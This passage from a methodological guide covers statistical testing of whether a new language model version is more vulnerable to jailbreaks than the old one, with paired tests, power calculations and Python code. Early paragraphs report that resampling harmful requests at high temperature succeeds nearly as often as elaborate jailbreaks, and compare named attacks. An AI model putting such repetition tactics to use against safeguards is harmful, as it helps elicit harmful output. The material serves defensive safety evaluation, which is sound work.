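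To separate the effect of the sampling settings from the effect of repetition, they then sent 100 harmful requests to Llama 2 13B Chat and drew 49 responses to each under every setting. The success rate on a single attempt stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 attempts rose steadily with temperature. At higher temperatures, many requests became less likely to succeed on a single attempt, but fewer had almost no chance, and a small chance per attempt is often enough to produce a success within 49 attempts.

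In another experiment, they sent 160 unmodified requests to the smaller Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each, at a temperature of 2. At least one attempt succeeded for 83% of the requests. An earlier study of 17 jailbreaks on these requests reported 88% for the best one, also with about 50 attempts. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that repetition alone can succeed nearly as often as an elaborate attack.

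How an attack divides its attempts also affects its measured success rate. Nguyen and colleagues compared DeepInception with an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request, using 50 requests to Vicuna, a small open model. When rewriting ran five separate searches and DeepInception had one response per request, rewriting succeeded on 64% of requests and DeepInception on 32%. When they cut rewriting to one search and gave DeepInception five responses, DeepInception succeeded on 66% and rewriting on 16%. If the results are treated as independent, these gaps are about 3.4 and 5.9 standard errors, so sampling error probably doesn't explain the reversal. The researchers made both changes at once, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

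Maple and colleagues discuss two successive releases of a benchmark. In version 0.5, jailbreaks raised the rate of unsafe responses by an average of 19.8 points, compared with 7.6 in version 1.0. The researchers warn against reading this drop as progress in safety, because the models, requests, attacks and judges had all changed. Among the three smaller models in the new release, the average rise was about 21 points, close to the old figure.

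### A procedure for comparing two versions

Before testing, the developer should write down the conditions and keep them the same for both versions.

| Condition | What to hold fixed |
|---|---|
| Attack prompts | Exact wording, or for automated attacks the program, the model that writes the prompts, the number of searches and rounds, and the stopping rule |
| Attempts | Number of responses per prompt, and whether one success is enough |
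| System prompt | Full text, and the format in which the program sends each request |
| Sampling | Temperature, other randomness settings, maximum response length and any reasoning settings |
| Software and hardware | Numerical precision, hosting service, and treatment of failed calls and retries |
| Judge | Model version, instructions, score threshold, and treatment of verdicts that the program cannot read |

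Small technical differences belong on this list. Chouldechova and colleagues repeated runs under settings that should have produced identical responses, but the responses differed slightly, possibly because of the number format and how they split the model across several processors.

The test itself then has four steps:

1. Run the old version again alongside the new one, and score both sets of responses with the same judge. An old score may reflect a judge or hosting service that has since changed. If the old version is no longer available, rescore its saved responses with the current judge.
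2. Run the old version a second time, and have the judge rescore some saved responses. A difference between the two runs that is too large for sampling error means that some condition is still changing.
3. Find the discordant prompts, where the attack succeeded against one version and failed against the other, and have people read both responses without knowing which version wrote them. Correct the judge's mistakes before testing for a regression, because that test depends entirely on these prompts.
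4. Have people read a random sample of the remaining prompts too. The judge may have missed a success or flagged both versions when only one gave a harmful response.

In the running example, the third step is quick because 8 successes against one version and 16 against the other leave between 8 and 24 discordant prompts. The fourth step matters because the judge described earlier would miss one or two real successes among the 400 responses, most likely from the new version. Human labels also contain errors. In the MLCommons benchmark, nine people labelled the same 40 responses and agreed closely on whether each was harmful, with a reliability score of 0.88, but a single person labelled the rest of the sample. It is worth having a second person read borderline responses, since a few labels could change the result.

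If the frozen prompts are used in training, the new version may refuse those exact prompts while remaining vulnerable to similar ones, and the comparison will make it look safer than it is. Testing on a second set of prompts that the training team has never seen guards against this.

If a release deliberately changes the system prompt or sampling settings along with the weights, the developer should also test each version as users receive it, because a rise in attack success rate caused by a new system prompt is still a safety regression. A further run with the new weights and the old prompt and settings shows whether the weights or the other changes caused the rise.

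## Testing whether a new version is worse than the old one

If the developer has held the test conditions fixed and checked the judge's labels, a rise from 8 to 16 successes is probably due to either a regression or chance. A significance test gives a p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least as large as the measured one if both versions had the same true attack success rate. Researchers usually call a difference significant when p is below 0.05. When the true rate has not changed, about 5% of tests with that threshold give a false alarm.

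### Why overlapping intervals don't settle the question

The Wilson intervals for the two versions, 2.0% to 7.7% and 5.0% to 12.6%, overlap, but intervals can overlap even when a difference is statistically significant. Schenker and Gentleman (2001), in *On judging the significance of differences*, describe checking for overlap as common among data analysts. *A “Significant” Shift in Statistical Interpretation in Ecology and Evolution*, a recent guide for authors and reviewers, still warns against the practice.

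Suppose the old version has rate r₁ with standard error SE₁, and the new version has rate r₂ with standard error SE₂. With normal intervals, the two are separate only if

r₂ − r₁ > 1.96 × (SE₁ + SE₂).

But the variances of independent rates add up, so the difference is already significant if

r₂ − r₁ > 1.96 × √(SE₁² + SE₂²).

The difference at which the intervals separate is always larger than the difference required for significance, because (SE₁ + SE₂)² exceeds SE₁² + SE₂² by 2 × SE₁ × SE₂. When the standard errors are equal, the intervals separate at a difference of 3.9 standard errors, but a difference of 2.8 is enough for significance. Any difference between those two values is significant even though the intervals overlap. For example, if 18 attacks had succeeded against the new version, its interval would be 5.8% to 13.8%. This would overlap the old version's interval by nearly two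 percentage points, but p would be about 0.04.

The overlap check is too strict because it allows for the worst error in both rates at once, with the old version's true rate at the top of its interval and the new version's at the bottom, and independent errors rarely line up that way. In one set of simulations in *Contrasting Diversity Values*, 95% intervals from the same population overlapped 99.5% of the time, so the check raised a false alarm in only 0.5% of cases. Intervals of 84% came closest to matching a test at the 5% level, so a developer who wants readers to compare versions by eye could plot those if the standard errors are similar.

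Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, give two shortcuts that work for independent samples. If the 95% intervals don't overlap, the p-value for the difference is below 0.05. If one interval contains the other sample's measured rate, the p-value is above 0.05. Neither shortcut settles the running example, because the intervals overlap but neither contains the other version's rate, so the developer has to test the difference directly.

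### Comparing the two totals

If the two versions had faced different prompts, or the developer had kept only the totals, the developer would treat the rates as independent. The standard error of the difference would then be √(0.0139² + 0.0192²), or 2.4 points. The 95% interval would be 4 ± 4.6 points, from a fall of 0.6 points to a rise of 8.6. The measured rise would be 1.69 standard errors, which gives a p-value of about 0.09.

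This calculation has the same weakness with rare successes as the Wald interval. Newcombe (1998), in *Improved Confidence Intervals for the Difference Between Binomial Proportions*, describes an alternative that combines the two Wilson intervals. Its lower limit uses the distance from the new version's rate down to its lower limit (3.0 points) and from the old version's rate up to its upper limit (3.7 points):

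4 − √(3.0² + 3.7²) = −0.8 points.

The upper limit uses the other two distances, 4.6 and 2.0 points, and comes to 9.0 points.

Fisher's exact test is a common choice for small counts. It takes the total of 24 successes as given and calculates how often a random division of them between the versions would be at least as uneven as 8 and 16. Here that happens 14% of the time. Bowyer and colleagues found that intervals based on this test are too wide, especially for small sets. They cite a 1969 proof that the test is equivalent to a Bayesian analysis with extreme priors that assume a perfect score for the first model and the worst possible score for the second.

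None of these results is significant at the 5% level. But all three methods fail to account for the fact that both versions answered the same 200 prompts.

### McNemar's test

Matching the results prompt by prompt gives this table:

| | Succeeds against new version | Fails against new version | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds against old version | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| Fails against old version | 10 | 182 | 192 |
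| Total | 16 | 184 | 200 |

The two versions had the same result on 188 of the prompts. Those prompts add equally to both totals, so the whole rise comes from the 12 discordant ones.

Each version's true rate is the probability that an attack succeeds against both versions plus the probability that it succeeds against that version alone. If the true rates are equal, an attack must be as likely to succeed against only the old version as against only the new one. Each discordant prompt is then equally likely to be a success against the old version or the new one.

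Twelve flips have 2¹² = 4,096 possible outcomes. Ten heads can occur in 66 ways, eleven in 12 ways and twelve in one way, so the chance of 10 or more is 79/4,096, or 1.9%. Doubling this to include equally uneven splits in the other direction gives p = 0.039, so the rise is now significant.

This is the exact form of a test that Quinn McNemar published in 1947. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) recommends it for checking whether a model has lost accuracy after engineers compress it or change how they run it.

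With so few discordant prompts, a single label can change whether the difference is significant. If a person reads the ten new successes and judges one response harmless, the split becomes 9 to 2 and p rises to 0.065. With fewer than six discordant prompts, the two-sided exact test cannot reach significance, since even a split of 5 to 0 gives p = 0.0625.

The exact test also raises false alarms less often than its 5% threshold suggests, because the number of heads must be a whole number. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, calculated false-alarm rates for 9,595 combinations of conditions with 10 to 100 pairs. The exact test's rate averaged 2.0%. The rate for McNemar's original formula, which uses the normal distribution, averaged 4.3% but slightly exceeded 5% in 29% of the combinations. They recommend the mid-p test, whose rate averaged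 3.5% and never exceeded 5%. For a two-sided test, its p-value is the exact p-value minus the probability of the observed split. In the running example, that is 0.039 − 0.016 ≈ 0.022.

The choice between the exact and mid-p tests can decide whether a borderline result is significant at the 0.05 level. In one medical example, seven children developed over-sensitive airways after a transplant and one child's airways returned to normal. The exact test gives p = 0.070, and the mid-p test gives p = 0.039.

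*Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) follows a common rule of using the exact test below 25 discordant pairs and a continuity-corrected version of McNemar's formula above that. Fagerland and colleagues advise against both, because the exact test is conservative and the correction makes the formula similarly conservative. A conservative test raises fewer false alarms than intended but also misses more regressions, which is the wrong trade-off for a safety test. The mid-p test is the better default. A developer who must guarantee the false-alarm rate still has a reason to prefer the exact test, but should choose before seeing the results.

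McNemar's test also measures only the net change. If an update blocks ten attacks that used to succeed and lets through ten that used to fail, p is 1. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, studied "negative flips", questions that an old model answered correctly and its successor got wrong. Across five updates of small open models, the older versions solved 43 to 125 problems on one programming benchmark, and the newer versions failed 10 to 17 of those. These were capability tests, but an update can likewise change which requests a model refuses. The newly successful attacks are therefore worth reading even when the overall rate has not risen.

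### An interval for the paired difference

If b prompts succeed only against the new version and c only against the old one, the difference in rates is (b − c)/n and its standard error is

SE = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n.

In the example, this is √(12 − 0.32)/200, or 1.7 points, compared with 2.4 without pairing. The 95% interval for the rise runs from 0.7 to 7.3 points. The new version is probably worse, but the true rise could be under one point or large enough to nearly triple the old version's measured rate.

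The formula is less reliable with small sets. Newcombe calculated its coverage for 9,100 combinations of conditions with 10 to 100 pairs and found an average of 85%. The errors were mostly in one direction, with the upper limit below the true difference in 12.6% of cases on average, which understates the regression. Another method combines Wilson limits, as in the unpaired case, and adjusts for the correlation between the two sets of results. Its coverage averaged 97% and never fell below 90%. For the running example, it gives an interval of 0.5 to 8.1 points.

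### When pairing helps

Miller explains why pairing helps in general. The variance of a difference is the sum of the two variances minus twice the covariance, which measures how far the two versions' results rise and fall together. If the same prompts tend to be dangerous for both versions, much of the random variation from the choice of prompts cancels out. In the running example, the correlation between the versions is 0.50 and pairing cuts the variance by 48%, about as much as doubling the number of prompts in an unpaired test would.

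The benefit of pairing depends on how many attacks succeed against both versions. The next table varies that number while keeping the totals at 8 and 16.

| Succeed against both | Only old | Only new | Exact p | Simple 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 16 | 0.15 | −0.8 to 8.8 points |
| 2 | 6 | 14 | 0.12 | −0.3 to 8.3 points |
| 4 | 4 | 12 | 0.077 | 0.1 to 7.9 points |
| 6 | 2 | 10 | 0.039 | 0.7 to 7.3 points |
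| 8 | 0 | 8 | 0.008 | 1.3 to 6.7 points |

In the first row, no attack succeeds against both versions, so the correlation is slightly negative and the interval is a little wider than the unpaired one. In the last row, every attack that worked on the old version still works on the new one, and so do eight others, which would rarely happen by chance. With four shared successes, the interval excludes zero even though the exact p-value is above 0.05, because the interval uses the normal approximation and the exact test is conservative. The mid-p value is 0.049.

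Greenland and colleagues' second shortcut also fails for paired data. Suppose 14 attacks succeed against the new version, including all 8 that succeeded against the old one. The new rate of 7% lies inside the old version's interval, but 6 attacks succeed only against the new version and none only against the old, which gives p = 0.031.

Kübler and colleagues found that comparing two versions question by question made the test much more sensitive on real data. They ran Llama 3.1 8B on 25,282 questions, then repeated the test with the model's working memory stored at lower precision. Accuracy fell by 0.79 percentage points. Only the original version answered correctly on 1,241 questions, and only the compressed version did on 1,042. The paired test gave a one-sided p-value (which counts only results in the direction of a decline) of about 0.00002, while an unpaired test of the same totals gives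 about 0.04.

The number of discordant items is not by itself evidence of a decline. Another compressed version changed the result on almost as many questions (8.7%, compared with 9.0%), but these split almost evenly, 1,095 to 1,106, and accuracy was unchanged. Running the same model again, or moving it to different hardware, changed 1.3% to 2.7% of results.

Randomness in the responses limits how much pairing helps. If all 200 prompts succeed 4% of the time, successes fall on random prompts in each run, so the old version's results can't be used to predict which prompts will succeed against the new one. Pairing then doesn't help, but it does little harm. The developer also can't pair individual prompts when an automated attack writes new ones for each version, but can pair the underlying harmful requests and record whether the attack succeeded on each one.

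The developer should stay with the paired test even if the pairing turned out to be unhelpful. In the table's first row, the unpaired test gives a smaller p-value (0.09) than the paired test (0.15), but running both and reporting the smaller value raises the false-alarm rate.

### Several responses per prompt

If the developer samples several responses to each prompt, they can compare the versions by calculating the difference in each prompt's success rate. The average of these differences is the change in the overall rate, and its standard error is their standard deviation divided by √n, where n is the number of prompts. For an any-of-k rate, each prompt has a single yes-or-no result per version, so McNemar's test applies unchanged.

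Treating every response as a separate pair exaggerates the evidence, as it does for a single rate. If each prompt gave the same result all five times, the discordant pairs would split 50 to 10 instead of 10 to 2, and p would fall from 0.039 to about 0.0000002.

Extra responses are often more useful for comparing two versions than for measuring one. If D is the variance of the true changes across prompts and W₁ and W₂ are the average response variances for the two versions, the variance of the measured change from K responses per prompt is

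(D + (W₁ + W₂)/K)/n.

More responses per prompt cannot reduce D, but D may be small if the update affected most prompts similarly. In the earlier prompt set, 16 prompts succeed half the time and 184 never do. If the update changed nothing, D is zero, and the paired standard error is 1.4 points with one response per prompt, 0.6 with five and 0.3 with 20. The standard error of a single version's rate on the same prompts never falls below 1.0 point, however many responses each prompt gets.

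Kübler and colleagues recommend a sign-flip permutation test for such data. If the two versions are equally vulnerable to a prompt, the difference for that prompt is as likely to be positive as negative. The test therefore flips the sign of each difference at random, recomputes the average, and repeats this thousands of times. The p-value is the share of these averages at least as far from zero as the observed one. Adding one to both the number of such averages and the number of rounds keeps the p-value above zero.

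With one response per prompt, the differences are all 1, 0 or −1, and the result matches the exact McNemar test apart from simulation error. This code runs both on the example:

```python
import numpy as np
from scipy.stats import binomtest

only_new, only_old, prompts = 10, 2, 200
print(binomtest(only_new, only_new + only_old).pvalue)  # 0.0386

# One difference per prompt: new success rate minus old success rate.
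diff = np.zeros(prompts)
diff[:only_new] = 1
diff[only_new:only_new + only_old] = -1

rng = np.random.default_rng(0)
signs = rng.choice([-1, 1], size=(20_000, prompts))
flipped = np.abs((signs * diff).mean(axis=1))
extreme = np.sum(flipped >= abs(diff.mean()) - 1e-12)
print((extreme + 1) / (len(flipped) + 1))  # about 0.039
```

For repeated responses, the developer replaces `diff` with the real differences. Using the full differences is better than counting which version did worse on each prompt, because a change from 0% to 80% is stronger evidence than a change from 0% to 20%. In one of Kübler and colleagues' simulations, the full differences gave p = 0.007, while the counts gave p = 0.073.

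### Families of prompts

Related prompts can make a paired test's p-value too small, just as they can make the interval for a single rate too narrow. If one template gets past the new version's defences, all the discordant prompts built from it may result from a single change.

Miller's clustered formula also works on differences. The sum of a family's differences replaces its number of successes, and the average difference replaces the overall rate.

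Suppose that, in the earlier set of ten templates with 20 requests each, all ten new successes use one template and the two attacks that stopped working use another. The average difference is 0.04, so the expected sum for each template is 0.8. The actual sums are 10, −2 and eight zeros. Their squared differences from 0.8 add up to 97.6, which gives a standard error of 4.9 points instead of 1.7 and an interval of −5.7 to 13.7 points.

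The sign-flip test needs a similar change. It must flip all the differences in a family together, because the family is now the independent unit. In this example, only two templates have nonzero sums, and every combination of signs gives a total at least as far from zero as the observed total, so the p-value is 1.

There is still strong evidence that one template has become more dangerous. Its results split 10 to 0 (p = 0.002). The developer could have singled out any of the ten templates, but even after multiplying by ten to correct for this, p is only 0.02. The developer should fix that weakness, but the test gives no evidence that the new version is more vulnerable to templates in general.

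### The probability that the new version is worse

People often misread a p-value as the probability that the versions are equally safe. Bowyer and colleagues point out that a Bayesian analysis can give the probability that one model's rate is higher than the other's. With uniform priors and no pairing, the updated distributions are Beta(9, 193) for the old version and Beta(17, 185) for the new one. Drawing many random values from each and comparing them gives a 95% probability that the new version's rate is higher.

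To use the pairing, the developer can put a uniform prior on the four cells of the table. The new version's share of the discordant prompts then follows Beta(11, 3), and the probability that this share is above one half is 98.9%. The remaining 1.1% is exactly half the two-sided mid-p value, so with this prior the two methods always agree. The 98.9% is the probability of any rise, however small. It depends on the prior, so a developer with good reason to think the update could not have affected refusals should put the probability lower.

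For small question sets, Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian model that estimates both language models' rates and the correlation between their results. They simulated paired evaluations with 3 to 100 questions. On the smaller sets, the non-Bayesian intervals, including the normal approximation and the bootstrap, contained the true difference much less often than they should have. The paired Bayesian intervals did better. An unpaired Bayesian interval was also reasonable and is easier to compute, but it is wider when the language models' results are correlated. As in their clustered simulations, they generated the data from the Bayesian model they recommend, which somewhat favours that method.

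### One-sided or two-sided

The two-sided tests above count large falls in the attack success rate as well as large rises, while a one-sided test counts only rises. For the running example, a one-sided test halves the exact McNemar p-value to 0.019 and the unpaired p-value to 0.045, so the unpaired result becomes significant without any change in the data.

Researchers use both one-sided and two-sided tests. *FutureBench* (2026), which compares prompt wordings on 902 questions, uses two-sided exact McNemar tests. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) uses one-sided tests because it tests whether a new training method improves on an older one. Kübler and colleagues also chose a one-sided test, to make declines easier to detect. Greenland and colleagues agree that a one-sided p-value is right for a one-sided question, but advise researchers to say when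 and why they use one.

A one-sided test usually suits a release decision, since a developer would not block a version for being safer. The developer must choose the direction before seeing the results. Choosing it afterwards, based on which version did worse, doubles the false-alarm rate from 5% to 10%. A large, unexpected fall in the attack success rate also deserves investigation, because it may come from a broken judge or a filter that blocks everything.

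### What a non-significant result means

A p-value above 0.05 does not show that nothing has changed. The unpaired test gave p = 0.09, but its interval includes both zero and a rise of 8.6 points, which would more than triple the old version's measured rate. Those data are compatible with both no change and a serious regression.

Small tests are especially likely to give such results. Suppose the developer had used only 50 prompts, with 2 successes against the old version and 4 against the new one. The rates would still be 4% and 8%. If one attack succeeded against both versions, the discordant prompts would split 3 to 1, giving p = 0.63 and an interval of −3.8 to 11.8 points. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning* leaves its smaller benchmarks untested because McNemar's test has too little power on them. Reporting the interval would be more useful because it shows how large a change the test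 could have missed.

Several non-significant results can be significant when combined. Greenland and colleagues give the example of five independent studies of the same hypothesis, each with p = 0.10, which a standard method combines to give p = 0.01. If a new version did worse than the old one on five separate test sets, each with p = 0.10, the developer would be wrong to count the results as five passes.

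Large tests can detect changes that may be too small to matter. With about 20,000 questions, Kübler and colleagues found a statistically significant drop of 0.3 points in a larger Llama model. Whether a change that small matters depends on the harm involved, which a p-value doesn't measure. To support a claim that the new version is worse by no more than a given margin, the developer needs the upper limit of the confidence interval for the difference to be below that margin. In the running example, the simple paired interval rules out a rise of 8 points but not one of 5.

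## Choosing the number of prompts

The power of a test is the probability that it detects a true rise of a stated size. Suppose the update really raised the attack success rate from 4% to 8%, with 5% of prompts succeeding only against the new version and 1% only against the old one, as in the running example. A paired test on 200 prompts would then find a significant rise about 65% of the time, and an unpaired test of the same totals would find one 39% of the time. The developer's paired test found a significant rise, but repeating it on 200 fresh prompts would miss the same regression about one time in three.

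Planners usually aim for 80% power at the 5% significance level, which means the test misses a rise of the planned size 20% of the time. The smallest rise a test can detect with this power is called its smallest detectable change.

### Half-width and smallest detectable change

The paired interval in the running example is 4 ± 3.3 points, but the test would not reliably catch a true rise only slightly above 3.3 points. If the true rise were exactly 3.3 points, the measured rise would fall below 3.3 about half the time. Those results would not be significant, so the test would miss the regression.

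To be detected 80% of the time, the true rise must be far enough above the significance threshold that only 20% of measured rises fall below it. In a normal distribution, 20% of results lie more than 0.84 standard errors below the centre. The threshold is 1.96 standard errors, so

smallest detectable change = (1.96 + 0.84) × SE = 2.80 × SE.

With a standard error of 1.7 points, this is 4.8 points.

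A test whose result is only just significant is therefore about half as large as it should be, because the required number of prompts grows with the square of this multiple and (1.96/2.80)² is 0.49. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives an example from a public leaderboard. Two models differed by 0.46 points on 10,042 questions, with p = 0.049, but detecting a gap of that size 80% of the time would take about twice as many questions. The p-value still stands, and Kotawala warns against using power calculated from an observed gap to argue that the gap is or isn't real. When planning a test, the developer should start from the smallest rise that would matter, regardless of what the last test showed.

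### Sample-size formulas

If each version gets its own prompts, the number needed per version is

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the true rates and 7.85 is 2.80² before rounding. For a rise from 4% to 8%, the sum in brackets is 0.0384 + 0.0736 = 0.112. Dividing by 0.04² gives 70, and multiplying by 7.85 gives about 550 prompts per version. A rise from 1% to 2% takes about 2,300, and a rise from 4% to 5% about 6,700. Kaur gets 4,670 per model for a fall from 1% to 0.5%, or 3,679 with a one-sided test.

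If both versions answer the same prompts, the number depends on q, the share of prompts that are discordant:

n = 7.85 × (q − rise²) / rise².

With 6% of prompts discordant and a rise of 4 points, this is 7.85 × 0.0584 / 0.0016, or about 290 prompts.

The table gives the unpaired number first, then the paired one. The paired numbers assume that three-quarters of the attacks that work on the old version still work on the new one, as in the running example.

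| Old rate | Rise of 1 point | Rise of 2 points | Rise of 4 points | Rise of 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2,320 / 1,170 | 770 / 480 | 280 / 210 | 85 / 75 |
| 4% | 6,740 / 2,350 | 1,860 / 780 | 550 / 290 | 125 / 85 |
| 10% | 14,750 / 4,700 | 3,840 / 1,370 | 1,030 / 430 | 195 / 110 |
| 20% | 25,580 / 8,630 | 6,510 / 2,350 | 1,680 / 680 | 290 / 150 |

When the old rate is low, a rise of a given number of percentage points is easier to detect, but a doubling is harder. Without pairing, detecting a doubling takes 195 prompts per version if the old rate is 10%, 550 if it is 4% and 2,320 if it is 1%. Raising the power to 90% increases every number by about a third, while using a one-sided test reduces it by about a fifth. If the prompts come in families, the developer also has to multiply the number of prompts by the design effect.

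Kotawala compared the two formulas on 40 pairs of real models and found that the unpaired formula required a median of 2.15 times as many questions as the paired one. A check on three of those pairs also supported the paired formula. Tests with its recommended number of questions, resampled from the real results, detected the gap 80% to 83% of the time.

Multiplying an unpaired calculator's sample size by one minus the correlation can give too few prompts for a paired test. For rates of 60% and 65% with a correlation of 0.3, a paired test needs 1,028 prompts. Kotawala reports that some standard calculations start from 736 prompts per version, which the adjustment reduces to 515, about half of what the test needs. The unpaired formula above gives about 1,470 for the same rates, so a developer can use it to check a calculator's result before adjusting it.

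The discordant share is the hardest input to guess. It is at least as large as the rise itself, and it is larger when an update also blocks some old attacks or when responses vary a lot from run to run. With 200 prompts, the smallest detectable change is 4.8 points if 6% of prompts are discordant and 6.7 points if 12% are. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) gives an example from comparisons of methods for answering questions about videos. On the same number of questions, a 3.0-point gain between two methods that rarely disagreed was more informative than a 3.5-point gain between methods that disagreed often.

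### At least six new successes

Both formulas use the normal approximation, but the exact McNemar test can't reach significance with fewer than six discordant prompts. If six prompts turn harmful and none turn safe, p = 0.031. Six is 12% of 50 prompts, so in a 50-prompt test a measured rise of less than 12 percentage points can't be significant. With 200 prompts, the minimum is 3 points.

A small test will therefore rarely detect a modest regression. Suppose the true attack success rate rises by 4 percentage points and no attack stops working. With 50 prompts, there will be two new successes on average, and the six or more needed to flag a regression will occur only 1.4% of the time. When the test does flag a regression, the measured rise will be at least 12 points, three times the true rise.

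Prompt sets of this size are common in jailbreak research. *GuidedBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) surveys 37 jailbreak studies, at least seven of which used a 50-prompt subset of AdvBench. Those studies mostly compare attacks, and the differences between attacks can be much larger than the difference between two versions of a model.

*Consistency Is Not Correction* (Sethi, 2026) used 60 mathematics problems to test methods that recheck a language model's answer and sometimes replace it. It reports that with 60 problems, an observed improvement of less than 10 points can't be statistically significant on the exact test. Even if no answer got worse, the test would detect a true improvement of 5 points 8% of the time, 10 points 56% of the time and 15 points 90% of the time. In the main check, the model had answered only four problems wrongly, so even correcting all four would have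 given p = 0.125.

A developer who wants to show that a patch works faces the same limit. If only five attacks succeeded against the old version, the exact test can't show a significant improvement even if the patch stops all five.

Alseelawi and Aljumaily (2026), in *Qistas*, did this calculation before collecting any data. They plan to test whether models refuse requests about some Iraqi communities more often than matching requests about others. They assumed that 30% of pairs would be discordant. Their earlier plan of 30 pairs would have produced about nine discordant pairs, enough to detect only a split of about 91% to 9%. They increased the number to 50 pairs, which is enough to detect a split of 84% to 16%. That is still a difference of about 20 percentage points in refusal rates, so the larger test can detect only very unequal treatment.

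The mid-p test has a slightly lower floor of five prompts, or 10 points with 50 prompts. It is also more powerful than the exact test, by about 3 points in Kotawala's simulations with 500 questions and accuracies of 50% to 90%. The gap can be larger when successes are rare. For the running example's rates and 200 prompts, the exact test has 56% power and the mid-p test has 66%, close to the normal approximation's 65%.

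When a plan is likely to produce fewer than about 20 discordant prompts, it is safer to compute the power directly:

```python
import numpy as np
from scipy.stats import binom

def midp_power(prompts, only_new, only_old, alpha=0.05):
    """Chance that the two-sided mid-p test flags a rise."""
    discordant = only_new + only_old
    total = 0.0
    for flips in range(1, prompts + 1):
        worse = np.arange(flips // 2 + 1, flips + 1)
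        p = (2 * binom.sf(worse - 1, flips, 0.5)
             - binom.pmf(worse, flips, 0.5))
        flagged = worse[p < alpha]
        total += (binom.pmf(flips, prompts, discordant)
                  * binom.pmf(flagged, flips, only_new / discordant).sum())
    return total

print(midp_power(200, only_new=0.05, only_old=0.01))  # about 0.66
```

### Miller's planning examples

Miller gives a version of the paired formula for K responses per prompt from each version. As before, D is the variance of the true changes across prompts, and W₁ and W₂ are the two versions' response variances:

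n = 7.85 × (D + (W₁ + W₂)/K) / rise².

In his first example, detecting a difference of 3 points takes 969 questions, so he concludes that new evaluations should have at least 1,000. The example assumes that the tester can compute each question's expected score exactly, so W₁ and W₂ are zero. It also assumes that both models' scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a correlation of 0.5, and it mistakenly sets D to 1/9. D should be 1/12, because each score has a variance of 1/12 and, with a correlation of 0.5, so does their difference. This correction reduces the number of questions to 727. A D of 1/9 corresponds to a correlation of one third.

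The second example has 198 questions and random responses, with W₁ and W₂ both 1/6. Miller calculates that sampling ten responses per question instead of one reduces the smallest detectable change from 13.2 to 7.5 points. With D corrected to 1/12, the smallest detectable change falls from 12.9 to 6.8 points. Extra responses help because randomness in the responses accounts for at least three-quarters of the variance when each question has only one response.

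Neither example fits a well-defended model, whose results are mostly zero and vary much less. With an old rate of 4% and the table's assumption about pairing, detecting a rise of 3 points takes about 430 prompts with one response each.

### Are 200 prompts enough?

Huang and colleagues argue that the 200 harmful questions in their benchmark are enough to compare jailbreak methods. They resampled their results with 10 to 200 questions and computed 95% intervals for each method's score. The average interval narrowed quickly up to about 100 questions and was 6.21 points wide at 200. They say gaps between methods typically exceed 10 points and that 200 questions give more than 90% power in pairwise comparisons.

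The power calculation holds for gaps of that size. A width of 6.21 points implies a standard error of about 1.6 points for each score, or 2.2 points for the difference between two independent scores. A 10-point gap is then 4.5 times the standard error of the difference, which gives about 99% power. Power stays above 90% for gaps as small as about 7.3 points.

But many of the gaps between methods are smaller than that. In the average scores that Huang and colleagues report for ten methods, 22 of the 45 pairs differ by more than 10 points, and 28 differ by more than 7.3. No method is more than 6.5 points ahead of the next one in the ranking. With 200 questions, you can distinguish strong methods from weak ones, but you can't reliably rank neighbours. Several methods also score close to zero and probably have much narrower intervals than the leaders, so the average width doesn't describe every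 method well.

The result doesn't carry over to ordinary attack success rates either. The benchmark scores each response by the share it contains of the details an attacker would need, and these fractional scores vary less than yes-or-no results with the same average. With yes-or-no results and no pairing, a test with 200 prompts would detect a difference between 20% and 30% only 64% of the time.

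If a developer's old version has a rate of 4%, 200 prompts can detect a rise of at least about 7.4 points without pairing and 5.2 points with it. That is enough to catch a rate that more than doubles, but a rise from 4% to 6% would usually go unnoticed.

### Spending a fixed budget

A developer who can afford only a certain number of responses has to choose between more prompts, more families and more responses per prompt. A reasonable order is:

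1. Choose the smallest rise that would matter.
2. Estimate D, W₁ and W₂ from earlier tests with several responses per prompt, or from a small pilot.
3. Spread the prompts over as many families as possible.
4. Add new prompts until they run out or become too expensive.
5. Spend what is left on further responses to the same prompts.
6. Compute the smallest detectable change, and rethink the test if it is larger than the rise in step 1.

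The second step takes the least work if it uses earlier results. Qiu used published results on SWE-bench Verified to predict how much a new system's score would vary if its 40 tasks came from only a few code repositories. Results from three earlier systems predicted this nearly as well as results from ten. A pilot can take more responses than it saves. On GSM-Symbolic, Qiu's pilot took 2,560 responses and a single evaluation took only 1,600, so the pilot is worthwhile only if the developer uses its estimates for many later tests. Qiu recommends at least 15 families in a pilot, because smaller pilots gave much less reliable predictions. If the pilot uses only part of a prompt set, Miller recommends drawing whole families.

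Adding prompt families should take priority over adding prompts within a family, because related prompts add little new information. In Qiu's example, a tester has a budget of 100 problems and wants the score's standard deviation to be at most 4 points. The predicted standard deviation is 3.9 points with 50 templates of two problems each and 6.4 points with 20 templates of five. With only 20 templates, doubling the number of problems per template would reduce the standard deviation by only about 2%.

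Grouping also matters when comparing models, even when the correlation within groups is small. In one of Kotawala's comparisons, two models differed by 6.6 points on a test covering 14 subjects. The ordinary formula gave a required sample of 432 questions, but correcting for how the gap varied between subjects raised it to 13,621. The intraclass correlation was only 0.036, but with about 860 questions per subject the design effect was 31.5. An update that weakens a model's defences against only one kind of attack could increase the required number of prompts in the same way.

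If new prompts are free and each response costs the same, one response per prompt is best. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) derives this for a different measurement, but the same argument applies here. With T responses from each version, the variance of the measured rise is (K × D + W₁ + W₂)/T, which grows with K unless D is zero.

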